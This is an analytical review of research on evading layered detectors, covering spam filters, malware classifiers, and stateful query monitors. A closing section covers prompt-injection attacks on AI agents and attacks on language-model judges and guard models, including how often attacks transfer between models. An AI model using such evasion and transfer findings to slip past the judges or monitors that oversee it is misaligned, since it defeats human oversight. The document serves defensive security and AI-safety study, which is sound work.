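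Most of the emails that had evaded the old tests triggered enough of the new ones to be blocked. In the later rounds, a spammer who had tuned emails to the filter's previous version did worse than one who hadn't tuned them, because the effort was wasted. A spammer who adapted to the new version did better, but the benefit shrank as the number of tests grew.

This is good evidence that new tests make old solutions obsolete, but weaker evidence about how long the benefit lasts. SpamAssassin's documentation doesn't say when its developers added each test, so Biggio and colleagues grouped the tests alphabetically. In practice, developers would add later tests in response to new tricks, but the alphabetical groups didn't reflect this. In 2010 Biggio and colleagues wrote that the model behind this experiment made unrealistic assumptions and had not given clear-cut conclusions.

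### What a count of changes leaves out

Counting the features a spammer must change treats every change as equally hard. Replacing a word is trivial, but moving to a mail server with a good reputation may be hard. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* had already used a measure that weights each feature by how hard it is to change. By that measure, a second filter that requires one hard change could add more protection than one that requires five easy ones.

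The count also assumes that a spammer can change each feature separately. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that attackers can't change correlated features independently, and that a malicious message must still serve its purpose after the changes. Rewriting one sentence might keep five tests in three detectors from going off, so that evading two of the detectors takes no extra work. But a spammer may be unable to remove a web link that sets off a test, because the link is the purpose of the email.

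Finally, the count leaves out the effort of discovering which changes work. *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge about word-based spam filters. An attacker who knew the exact weight the filter gave each word could do a given amount of damage by changing fewer than 20 words per email. The same damage took more than 60 changed words with partly wrong information about the weights, and more than 400 with no information about them. Keeping the weights secret in these experiments helped the defender more than going from one detector to ten did in the SpamAssassin experiment.

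### Learning from a filter's answers

Secrecy is hard to keep if the attacker can test messages. Researchers could measure this with the early statistical filters, which learned from examples what words were typical of spam. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought that the variety of filters in use made a single attack less likely to work widely.

A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two types of filter trained on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail, as spammers already did. Without any feedback from the filters, they could get half of the blocked spam past one filter by adding 112 words, and past the other by adding 149.

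Lowd and Meek's results give some support to the argument from variety. They took words from four public collections of English, and the collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other. A spammer who had to use a single collection would have needed roughly 256 words to get a typical blocked message past both filters, though a better choice of words might have reduced that number. The sum of the separate figures for the two filters is 261, so the second filter's effect on the spammer's work was close to additive.

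Feedback made both filters much easier to beat. For the first filter, the number of words needed fell from 112 to 59 with about 3,000 test messages, and to 29 with about 62,000. For the other, it fell from 149 to 20 with about 4,300 test messages, and to 9 with about 69,000. A spammer who sends more test messages therefore needs fewer words, so neither number means much without the other.

These numbers also show that a single joint verdict is weak protection. Each filter combined nearly 290,000 features into one answer, spam or not spam, yet a few thousand test messages were enough to find a good set of words, because small differences between the messages revealed which words helped. If hiding the separate results were enough to make the work multiply, that search would have been hopeless. The work multiplies only if the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt, which is a much stronger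 condition than not knowing which filter rejected the message.

Lowd and Meek argue that making a filter give random wrong answers at a fixed rate doesn't solve the problem, because a spammer can send more test messages and average out the errors, while ordinary users have to live with them. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), Biggio and colleagues studied the related idea of using several classifiers and some randomness to keep an attacker from learning enough about the system. That study used the same unrealistic model as their experiment with added tests, so it didn't settle whether the approach works.

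Whether test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek think sending 100,000 of them would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. The spammer does this testing once and can use the results for every later message until the defender changes the filter.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%. Once retrained on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary, and it gave the spammers no chance to look for new words after the retraining. How well retraining works in practice depends on whether the defender can repeat it faster than spammers can adapt.

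The more accurate of the two filters was also easier to beat with test messages. It missed 31% less spam than the other on ordinary mail, but its most useful words had much larger weights.

### Making one filter rely on more evidence

If a filter is fragile because it depends on a few features, its designer can try to spread the weight more evenly across features. Kolcz and Teo proposed this in 2009, and Biggio and colleagues tested in 2010 whether two standard training methods would do it as a side effect. Bagging trains each member of an ensemble on a different random sample of the training emails. The random subspace method trains each member on a different random selection of features. Both methods then average the members into a single filter with one set of weights, so an attacker still faces only one check, though it may be harder to evade.

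Against an attacker with full knowledge, bagging always made the word-based filters harder to evade, though often only modestly. Random feature subsets helped one type of word-based filter slightly and the other not at all. With SpamAssassin's tests, random subsets usually helped, while bagging made little difference.

The likely explanation is that SpamAssassin has a small group of strong tests. When each ensemble member is trained on a random selection of features, it often lacks some of these tests and has to learn to use weaker evidence. Under bagging, every member has access to the strong tests and relies on them.

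SpamAssassin's developers had reached a similar conclusion and adjusted their training program's weights by hand because they didn't consider them reliable enough. The adjusted weights were slightly less accurate on ordinary mail than weights trained purely for accuracy, but they were spread much more evenly and made the filter much harder for a fully informed attacker to evade. Against attackers with little knowledge, the trained weights did as well or better.

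Averaging lets a very good score on one part make up for a bad score on another, a weakness the any-alarm rule avoids. The 2010 paper cites evidence that an impostor can get past identity checks that combine several physical traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, by faking only one of them. The second trait then adds no work for the impostor, even though a fake face is no help in making a fake fingerprint. Whether the work of beating each check adds up therefore depends on the rule for combining the verdicts as well as on the evidence behind them.

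Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, tried to limit how far a spammer can alter a message to evade detection. A filter trained to separate spam from legitimate mail learns only the boundary between them, so it may accept a message that resembles no real email, as long as it differs from known spam. Their system combines such a filter with two others, one trained only on legitimate mail and one trained only on spam. A final model accepts a message only if the three filters' scores resemble those of legitimate mail.

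On 5,000 emails from the TREC 2007 collection, the system was about as accurate as the ordinary filter when there was no attack. As the simulated spammer changed more words, the system's detection rate fell more slowly than the ordinary filter's. The filter trained only on legitimate mail did badly by itself, but it helped in the combination because some changes that make a message look less like spam also make it look less like normal mail. When two checks conflict in this way, beating both can take more changes than the total needed to beat each one separately.

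### Machine-written spam

That defence relies on altered spam looking different from real mail, but language models can write spam that looks similar. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, a 2026 paper, used models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to write phishing emails, and their wording was closer to legitimate mail than that of older phishing emails. The paper concludes that such emails are more likely to evade detection. That is plausible, but similarity of wording doesn't measure how often a filter misses them.

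There is more direct evidence that rewriting weakens filters from different developers at once. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports an earlier study in which rephrasing emails with a language model substantially reduced the detection accuracy of Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, the commercial filter Proofpoint and simpler statistical models.

If the same rephrased email gets past all three filters, the second and third cost the spammer nothing. Separate drops in accuracy don't establish that, because each filter might still catch the emails that the others miss. A test of the stack would have to count the emails that pass every filter, and then let the spammer revise the ones that fail. (How often an input made to fool one detector also fools another is a separate measurement, and researchers have made it in more detail for malware.)

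Replacing the older filters with language models may close this gap, and *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* expects defenders to do so increasingly. But *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the robustness of such detectors against deliberate attack as understudied. A second language model that judges the same wording could also share the first one's weaknesses.

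A filter that checks something other than the wording is more likely to add to the spammer's work. Gmail's filtering, for example, also uses Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites. A language model can rewrite an email in seconds, but a spammer who needs to send readers to a fraudulent website still has to find a web address that Safe Browsing hasn't flagged.

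## Does combining malware detectors stop deliberate evasion?

Disguised malware must still work, but its author can add material to the file that does nothing when the program runs, and a detector may still count that material as evidence. Published results on ensembles of malware detectors differ widely. In one experiment, an ensemble flagged about nine in ten disguised files, most of which a majority vote would have accepted. In another, an attack got 99.5% of malicious programs past two detectors at once.

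### Using disagreement as a warning

In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) studied PDFrate, a detector for malicious PDF documents. It takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on features such as the number of scripts in the document. Each tree is trained on a random part of the training files using random selections of the 202 features, so the trees differ. PDFrate normally classifies a document as malicious if more than half of the trees vote that way.

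Smutz and Stavrou added a third verdict, "uncertain", for files that between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious". The trees' votes tend to agree on documents similar to the training documents and to split on documents unlike any of them. Many disguised files get the "uncertain" verdict because the disguise makes them look less like known malware without making them look like ordinary documents.

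They tried this on nine kinds of disguise from two independent studies of evasion, with 100 documents of each kind. Six kinds add harmless-looking material to a malicious document, and three insert malicious content into a harmless one. The table shows the results for a version of PDFrate trained on a public collection of 10,000 documents.

| Disguise | Accepted by a majority vote | Accepted once split votes count as uncertain | Marked uncertain |
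|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless material added | 87% | 11% | 89% |
| Malicious content planted | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| All nine kinds | 91% | 29% | 70% |

Only three of the 900 documents received a clear verdict of "malicious", so the benefit depends on what the defender does with the uncertain ones. A defender can send them to an analyst or a slower tool, which must then classify the hardest files correctly. If the defender blocks them instead, the new rule amounts to lowering the threshold from half of the trees to a quarter.

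Either way, some harmless documents are affected too. On 100,000 documents from a real network, this version marked about 1.6% of the harmless ones as uncertain, or about 1,600 documents, while only 273 in the whole set were malicious. A version trained on more than 100,000 documents marked 0.46% of the harmless ones as uncertain. Retraining the first version on 200 documents it had flagged in a separate sample of 10,000 lowered its rate to 0.2%, almost as low as retraining it on the entire sample.

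A wider uncertain range gives more protection but marks more harmless documents as uncertain. With the better-trained version, one kind of disguise got past a majority vote 84% of the time. An uncertain range of 35% to 65% reduced that to 12%, and the full range of 25% to 75% reduced it to 7%. The wider range raised the share of harmless documents marked uncertain from 0.26% to 0.46%.

Smutz and Stavrou also applied the method to more than 100,000 Android apps, using data from the Drebin malware detector. They left one family of malware at a time out of the training data and tested the ensemble on it. On average, the ensemble flagged 83% of the unfamiliar family's apps as malicious or uncertain, while Drebin's single classifier detected 51%. However, the ensemble also flagged nearly 5% of harmless apps, compared with about 1% for Drebin.

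Splitting up the features mattered much more than splitting up the training data. Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 support vector machines, a type of classifier that already had an effective attack against it. The ensemble flagged none of the 200 attack files when each member learned from a random part of the training data, but 191 when each member used a random tenth of the features. Biggio and colleagues had found something similar with SpamAssassin's tests.

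The ensemble was hard to tune. When each member used an eighth of the features instead of a tenth, the ensemble flagged only 6 of the 200 attack files. With a twentieth, it flagged 199 of them but also 98% of harmless files.

All nine disguises predate the uncertain verdict, so nobody had adapted them to it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about attacks already in circulation than about an attacker who knows that a split vote raises suspicion.

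### An ensemble in an open contest

Defenders who test their own systems may overlook attacks that an outsider would find. In a 2020 contest, independent teams attacked the submitted detectors instead. According to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), attackers could submit files to each detector and see only the verdict. Their ranking depended partly on how many queries they made, and the organisers ran the final files in a sandbox to confirm they still worked.

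The winning defence was PEberus, which Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe in *Against All Odds*. It combined classifiers that used different sets of features with signatures of known malware. It also checked for suspicious content in parts of a file that have no effect when the program runs, and a monitor compared each new query with earlier ones. PEberus flagged a file if any of these parts raised an alarm. Defenders could not win by blocking everything, because the contest allowed false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files. Entries also had to detect at least 90% of ordinary malware.

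Among the altered files that still worked and beat at least one defence in the contest, 23% beat PEberus, while 58% and 94% beat two other defences. These percentages overstate how often attempts succeeded because they exclude those that every defence blocked, but they allow a fair comparison between the defences.

Of the files, 23% beat PEberus and only 6% failed against the weakest defence, so at least 17% beat both. Stacking the two would therefore have lowered the 23% to 17% at best.

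One team got all 50 of the contest's malware samples past PEberus with 741 queries, or about 15 per sample. The successful attacks exploited the fact that all of PEberus's file checks were static, meaning they examined a file without running it. If the harmful part of a program becomes visible only when the program runs, signatures, classifiers and checks for unused regions can all miss it for the same reason. More static checks might make evasion harder, but they still wouldn't show what the program does when it runs.

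It is hard to say how much the combination itself contributed, because Quiring and colleagues did not test PEberus with individual parts removed. Other years of the contest don't settle this either. The 2019 contest had no track for defenders, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. In 2021 the defence that allowed the fewest evasions won, as MRG Effitas (2021) announced, and a layered defence, described in Mosquera's *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, came second. The entries differed in many other ways, so the ranking doesn't show how much layering helped.

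### Watching for repeated queries

The monitor in PEberus used evidence that the other parts lacked, namely the similarity between submitted files. An attacker who doesn't know how a detector works has to test many versions of a file, and those versions usually resemble each other. A monitor can detect the series even if each file looks harmless on its own.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) made an early case for this approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* and expected it to give defenders a much-needed advantage. They also introduced query blinding, a class of attacks designed to evade it. A monitor has to link related queries, so it loses its evidence if an attacker can hide the connection between them.

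The design of the monitor makes a large difference. In *MalProtect* (2023), an attack that relied on repeated queries succeeded more than 70% of the time on average against malware detectors without a monitor. With earlier monitors, it succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases, and with MalProtect, at most about 18% of the time. But the attack chose its changes at random and did not try to make its queries look unrelated, so an attacker who knew about the monitor might do better.

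Monitoring also does little against an attacker who needs few queries or none. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers sent thousands of test messages, but an attack that uses 15 queries per sample gives a monitor much less to detect. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can do all the testing on that copy, without sending any queries to the monitored system.

### When the attacker has a copy of every detector

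*MultiEvasion* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks made with complete knowledge of several neural networks that classify Windows programs from their raw bytes. The networks were based on published designs from security companies, and an attack counted as successful only if it got past all of them.

A second network stopped nearly all programs altered to evade the first one alone, but almost none of those altered to evade both. The best attacks built for a single network evaded it 99.9% of the time, but no more than 5.6% of the altered programs evaded both networks. When Liu and colleagues built an attack for both, 99.5% of the programs evaded the pair.

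The two networks in that test processed the bytes in the same format. Liu and colleagues also paired a network that reads a program as a sequence of bytes with one that reads it as a greyscale image. This pair was somewhat harder to beat, but the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time. Turning bytes into pixels adds no new evidence, so both detectors can still respond to changes in the same bytes.

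Adding a third network helped much more, cutting the success rate to 18.3%, or 24.4% with a slower version of the attack. These figures cover only two attack methods, and a better one might succeed more often. Still, the drop is large given that the attacker knows every detail of all three networks.

With extra detectors, attacks also had to change more bytes. Against a single network, an existing attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when it could change 4% of the bytes that the network read. Against three networks, the joint attack succeeded 2% of the time when it could change 16% of the bytes, and 18.3% of the time when it could change 32%. In this sense, the work grew with each detector, as it does when spam filters use separate tests. But a computer makes these changes automatically, in minutes at most, so the extra changes may add little work for a malware author.

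### When averaging makes things worse

Under the any-alarm rule, adding a detector can't help an attacker, but it might if the ensemble combines its members' scores. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) compared six Android malware detectors against 26 attacks, using 800 malicious apps from each of two collections. Four detectors were single neural networks, and two were ensembles that averaged their members' scores.

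The fairest comparison is between one of the single networks and the two ensembles, because all three were trained on the same mixture of attacks. One ensemble had an extra training goal meant to make its members differ. The table shows how much altered malware each of the three still detected.

| Apps and attack | Single network | Ensemble | Ensemble trained for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin apps, imitating harmless apps | 80% | 83% | 78% |
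| Drebin apps, strongest mixed attack | 63% | 36% | 51% |
| Androzoo apps, imitating harmless apps | 23% | 49% | 46% |
| Androzoo apps, strongest mixed attack | 19% | 37% | 30% |

Both ensembles did better than the single network on the newer apps, from the Androzoo collection, but much worse against the strongest attack on the older Drebin apps. They also had no advantage on unaltered Drebin malware, of which all three detectors missed between 1.6% and 2%. The false-alarm rate on Drebin was 3.7% for the single network and 5% for the ordinary ensemble.

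Li and Li conclude that an ensemble improves robustness when its members are already robust enough, but has unpredictable effects when they are vulnerable. Their results for the strongest attack don't fully fit this explanation, since the ensembles helped where the comparable single network was weak and hurt where it was stronger. But the ensemble members are not copies of that single network, so the comparison can't rule out the explanation.

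They also prove a limit on how much averaging can help. They measure a network's error as the squared gap between its score and an ideal detector's score. If the members' errors don't tend to cancel out, the average of five networks has at least one fifth of the error of the best one. Averaging can therefore divide the error by five at most, whereas the multiplication argument implies that five networks would raise it to the fifth power. The ensemble's error has no matching upper limit, and it can be arbitrarily large if the members are vulnerable.

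Training for diversity did not reliably produce it. Li and Li measured how closely the members' scores moved together under attack. For the ordinary ensemble, the average correlation between two members was 0.40 when the malware imitated harmless apps and 0.18 under the strongest attack. For the ensemble trained for diversity, it was 0.56 and 0.39. (These are correlations between scores, not between misses, so they can't go into the formula for the joint miss rate.)

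Li and Li then sent 800 apps, altered to fool one of their own ensembles, to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners on each file. Before the changes, about 99% of the apps set off at least 24 scanners. Afterwards, most set off fewer than 25. Scanners from McAfee, Comodo and Symantec were vulnerable, while those from Kaspersky, ESET and F-Secure were barely affected. No app got past all the scanners, so the any-alarm rule would have blocked all 800.

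Few people would block a file because one scanner in 70 flagged it. Li and Li themselves counted an app as malware only if at least five scanners flagged it. The attack also looks stronger in these numbers than it was, because many of the changes probably broke the apps. Of eight apps that ran in a test environment before being altered, only three still ran afterward.

### Attackers who switch methods

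A defence can do well against each attack in a test and still fail against someone who picks an attack to suit that defence. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) compared 12 detectors, 15 attacks and 8 defences on five datasets of malware, network traffic and spam. The detectors included three ensembles: one of neural networks, one of tree-based models and one of both.

On network traffic data, whether an ensemble helped depended on the attack. One attack fooled a single decision tree almost every time but fooled the ensemble of tree-based models only 51% of the time. Another, which needs only the detector's verdicts, fooled both almost every time. A third fooled the ensemble of neural networks 98% of the time but fooled logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted features, 6% of the time.

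Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker combine several methods and adjust the mixture to the target. This attacker succeeded more than half the time against all three ensembles. They conclude that neither ordinary ensembles nor existing ways of training them guarantee better protection against an adaptive attacker. The results support this conclusion, which is narrower than the claim that ensembles never help.

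Retraining on a weighted mixture of attacks worked better. Detectors retrained this way caught between 82% and 98% of the adaptive attacks, while some retrained on a simple average of the same kinds of examples caught as few as 5%. But the adaptive attacker in this test never did better than the most successful of six known attacks, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would do against a new attack. Most of the experiments also changed the numbers that a detector extracts from a file or connection, not the file or connection itself, and some of those changes might be impossible in practice.

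Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*, found a similar drop in detection when looking for malware in encrypted network traffic. They tested Omni, an existing ensemble designed to keep its members different from any model an attacker might build to imitate it. Omni detected more than 80% of the disguised traffic when the attacker used a fixed mixture of methods, but 22% when the attacker adjusted the mixture in response to the results.

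Zhuang and colleagues' own ensemble still had a detection rate of 75% to 80% against the adjusting attacker. During training, the ensemble repeatedly changes the weights of its members while a simulated attacker changes its mix of attacks. This result is promising, but the simulated attacker and the test attacker follow the same model of behaviour, and a real attacker may be less predictable.

### Knowledge, feedback and information

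Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much the attacker knew. In Smutz and Stavrou's experiments, an attacker who knew PDFrate's features, training data and type of classifier got 33 of 100 documents accepted as harmless. Attackers who used the same basic disguise but knew less got between 2 and 10 accepted. Liu and colleagues' attacker, who had exact copies of the networks, did far better. Ensembles did well mostly against attackers who lacked some knowledge of the detector, and a defender who publishes the detector or ships it to customers can't count on that.

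Attackers can use a detector's verdicts to make up for not knowing how it works. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an attack that learns from experience which changes to make and when to query a detector. Using only verdicts, it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors with three different feature sets. What it learns also carries over to new malware samples and other detectors, so some of the learning needs to be done only once. This success rate suggests that hiding scores and internal details, as Smutz and Stavrou recommend, is weak protection if the attacker can keep asking for verdicts. However, the average doesn't show how many samples would evade all seven detectors together.

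The third difference is whether the detectors use different information. In Smutz and Stavrou's tests, one disguise worked on 93 of 100 documents because it hid the malicious content where PDFrate didn't check. All 1,000 trees received the same incomplete description, so most of them gave the same wrong answer, with little disagreement to raise suspicion. With a better training set, 81 documents still got through. Extracting the hidden content helped far more than adding trees would have. Both versions of PDFrate then recognised it easily, with at least 97% of the trees voting "malicious".

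Recent papers still treat the number or variety of models as protection in itself. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), for example, describes ensembles as more resistant to attack than single models. Given the results of Li and Li and of Zhang and colleagues, ensembles are more resistant only with some combination rules and against some attackers.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found no single defence that held up both against attacks on a detector's extracted features and against attacks that alter working programs. It concludes that robustness depends on both the detector and the threat. It proposes training a separate detector for each kind of attack and flagging a program if any of them raises an alarm, but this proposal has not yet been tested.

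Two detectors trained on different attacks may still analyse the same stored file. Liu and colleagues suggest adding dynamic analysis, which means running a program and observing its behaviour. An attacker would then have to make the program look harmless in storage and behave harmlessly under observation, while keeping its ability to do the intended damage. In the 2020 contest, the organisers ran each final file to check that it still behaved like malware, which gave them the behavioural evidence that PEberus lacked.

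## When does a file made to fool one detector also fool another?

An attack transfers if an input made to fool one detector also fools another. Suppose an attacker needs an hour per file to fool either of two detectors. Fooling both takes two hours per file if no attacks transfer and one hour if they all do. If 80% transfer, the average is an hour and twelve minutes, assuming the changes made for the second detector don't undo the earlier ones.

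Transfer also helps attackers who can't test files on the second detector, because they can develop each file using only a copy of the first and then submit it to the second once.

### Two detectors for malicious PDFs

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, measured transfer in both directions between two detectors of malicious PDFs. One was a reimplementation of PDFrate, the ensemble of decision trees that Smutz and Stavrou studied. The other was Hidost, which was meant to resist evasion. When its designers tried the strongest attack they could think of on 5,000 malicious files, Hidost's misses rose only from 28 to 30.

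Xu and colleagues chose 500 malicious PDFs that both PDFrate and Hidost caught. Their program made random changes to each file and ran the changed versions in a sandbox to check that they still behaved like malware. It then kept changing the most promising versions until one passed the detector. The attack used the detector's scores but required only rough knowledge of what the detector examined. On one desktop computer, it got all 500 files past PDFrate in under six days and all 500 past Hidost in about two.

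The researchers then tested each detector on the files that had evaded the other. Versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 original files, while versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only 2. For each original file, the program had produced about 34 versions that evaded PDFrate and only about six that evaded Hidost, so a shortage of attempts can't explain the difference.

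Adding PDFrate to Hidost therefore does little to stop this attacker, because 78% of the files that beat Hidost also beat PDFrate. But adding Hidost to PDFrate stops nearly all the files made to beat PDFrate, so the attacker has to run a second search.

An attacker who starts with no finished files can choose which detector to beat first. Search times from Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long each order would take, though they did not attack the pair as one system. The search took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost, so beating PDFrate first and then Hidost would take about seven days. Beating Hidost first would take less than two days and leave 112 files that still had to get past PDFrate, for a total of about three days, which is less than the direct search against PDFrate alone took. The real total could be higher, because those 112 files might be unusually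 hard, or the changes that beat PDFrate might make Hidost flag a file again.

This could not have been predicted from the files the detectors missed before any were altered. Before choosing the 500 files, Xu and colleagues ran both detectors on 1,384 unaltered malicious PDFs. PDFrate missed 6 and Hidost missed 882, with 4 files missed by both. If the misses were independent, the expected overlap would be 3.8. PDFrate missed too few files for a precise comparison, but the misses look independent, and multiplying the two miss rates would have given a defender almost exactly the right joint miss rate for unaltered malware.

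### Why the attack transferred in one direction

Hidost and PDFrate use different features of the same file. A PDF stores its contents as a tree of objects. The pages, for example, are under the document's root. Hidost checks which of 6,087 paths through this tree the file contains. PDFrate uses the number, size and position of objects, along with details such as the author and creation date.

To beat Hidost, the program had to add or remove paths, which meant adding or removing objects. These changes also altered the counts and positions that PDFrate uses. But many of the changes that beat PDFrate had little effect on Hidost, because Hidost records only whether a path exists and ignores additional objects along it. In one case, adding pages from a harmless document raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

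PDFrate relied on fonts because malware authors rarely bother to include text, while almost every real document has some. The number of fonts therefore works well for identifying malware in a test collection, but an attacker can change it without affecting the malicious code. Xu and colleagues suspect that all the features of both detectors have this weakness.

### Detectors that read programs differently

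Transfer was much weaker in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested three detectors on Windows programs. One is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and another is a set of decision trees that uses statistics about the file. The third computes a fuzzy hash, a short fingerprint that stays similar when a file changes slightly, and compares it with those of known malware.

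They altered malware programs to fool one detector at a time, using changes meant to keep the programs working. The table shows how much of the malware each detector caught before and after the changes. The starting rates differ between rows because the attack software could process more programs for some target detectors than for others.

| Detector attacked | Caught by neural network | Caught by decision trees | Caught by fuzzy hash |
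|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Decision trees | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| Fuzzy hash | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

The first row is the best evidence of weak transfer. The neural network missed 1,158 more programs after the attack, but the decision trees missed only 90 more. The second row is less informative because the attack did not work well even on the decision trees, so there was little to transfer. The fuzzy hash also had an unusual advantage because its database contained the original version of every test program. Its results show that it recognises altered copies of known malware but not whether it would detect anything new.

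Salman and colleagues also combined the detectors, using 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs. The any-alarm rule caught 99% of the malware altered to fool the neural network, and a majority vote caught 76%. But the any-alarm rule also flagged 40% of the unaltered harmless programs, compared with 1% for the majority vote. (Their ensemble results for malware altered to fool the fuzzy hash can't be right. All three detectors supposedly caught the same 292 programs, but the fuzzy hash caught only 63.)

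The ensemble helped only against attacks on one detector at a time. Salman and colleagues expect that beating a majority of the detectors would take more changes and make a program easier to recognise as altered, but they didn't build such an attack. Liu and colleagues' attack on two networks at once succeeded almost every time, even though files made to beat one network rarely beat both. Low transfer means the attacker has to account for the second detector, which may or may not be hard.

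The learned search method in *REPLICANT* transfers to new detectors better than the files it produces. Files made to evade one Android detector evaded others that use different features 42.5% of the time. The search succeeded nearly twice as often when it could adapt each file to the new detector.

### Sensitivity and shared features

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer depends on when both detectors use the same features. For small changes to an input, they show that

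effect on the second detector ≈ ε × S × R

Here ε (epsilon) is the size of the change to the input. S, the second detector's sensitivity, is how quickly its error grows when the input changes in the worst direction. R measures how closely that direction matches the worst direction for the first detector. An attack made for the first detector works as well on the second as one made for the second if R is 1, and has no effect on the second if R is 0.

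R is the same whichever detector the attacker starts with, but S is a property of the detector the attack is transferred to. An attack can therefore transfer well from a robust detector to a sensitive one but poorly in the other direction. The formula doesn't cover PDFrate and Hidost, because they use different features and some changes to a file affect only one of them.

Transfer also depends on how complicated the first detector is. A complicated model tends to have quirks from its training data, and an attack that exploits one may fail on other models. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built against simpler models usually transferred better, both for handwritten digits and for Android malware. The simpler models were also harder to evade than complicated models of the same type.

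The attacker had no access to the target and trained a substitute on separate data of the same kind. For the digits, attacks transferred about as well when the substitute was trained on only a fifth of that data. Keeping a detector secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can collect similar examples and guess which features it uses.

The same type of detector can be much easier to fool in one setting than in another. Attacks made on other models readily fooled ensembles of decision trees that classified digits, because a small change to nearly every pixel was likely to affect every tree. In Android malware detection, the attacker could change at most 30 of 5,000 features, which was rarely enough to affect all the trees.

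Attacks can transfer at very high rates between detectors that share features and training data, but such detectors can also respond differently to the same changes. In *Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection* (2022), Hu, Wang and colleagues tested Android detectors that shared both. More than 90% of the examples made by attacking one model also fooled a neural network once the attack could change enough features. Against three simpler models, the attacks they tried succeeded at most 40% of the time.

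Hu and colleagues also tried to raise transfer by spreading the changes over many features instead of concentrating them on the few most important to the model under attack. Spreading the changes raised the highest success rates by only a few percentage points, and usually did worse when the attack could change few features. Most of the transfer came from what the detectors had in common.

Shared data matters partly because models trained on it tend to learn the same shortcuts. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews evidence that different models use similar fragile features, which are useful for classifying ordinary examples but easy for an attacker to change. PDFrate's font count is one such feature, and any other detector trained on object counts from the same PDFs would probably learn to use it too.

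Recent work on malware supports this explanation. *Phantomware* (2026) found that attacks were more likely to transfer between similar models trained on similar data. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer scores of up to about 0.8, even with limits on the changes an attacker could make. Because 0.8 is a maximum, a typical pair of detectors may share far fewer weaknesses.

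### Transfer between language models

Most studies of how attacks transfer between language models measure the models' own resistance, not that of separate verifiers. They are still relevant because the agent's own resistance is one of the checks in a stack, and the judge is often a similar model.

The largest set of results comes from a public competition to hijack agents, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

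Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

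If every attack that beats a robust model also beats a weaker one, putting the weaker model behind the robust one adds no protection. This was not quite true in the competition, where the other models resisted between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had beaten Opus. But the test included only 44 attacks from Opus, and some attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. Some of the apparent failures to transfer are therefore due to chance. On the other hand, participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated transfer.

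*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on open models acting as judges transferred from one model to another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. A second judge would therefore stop less than half of the attacks that beat the first. Attacks on committees of different models succeeded 39.4% of the time with three models and 19.3% with seven.

Attacks rarely transferred between guard models in one test of guards that check images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), attacks succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they were made for but at most 3.7% of the time on any other. The paper attributes this to the guards using different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers, while the attack was tuned to only one. These attacks were designed to cause false alarms, so attacks designed to cause misses might transfer differently.

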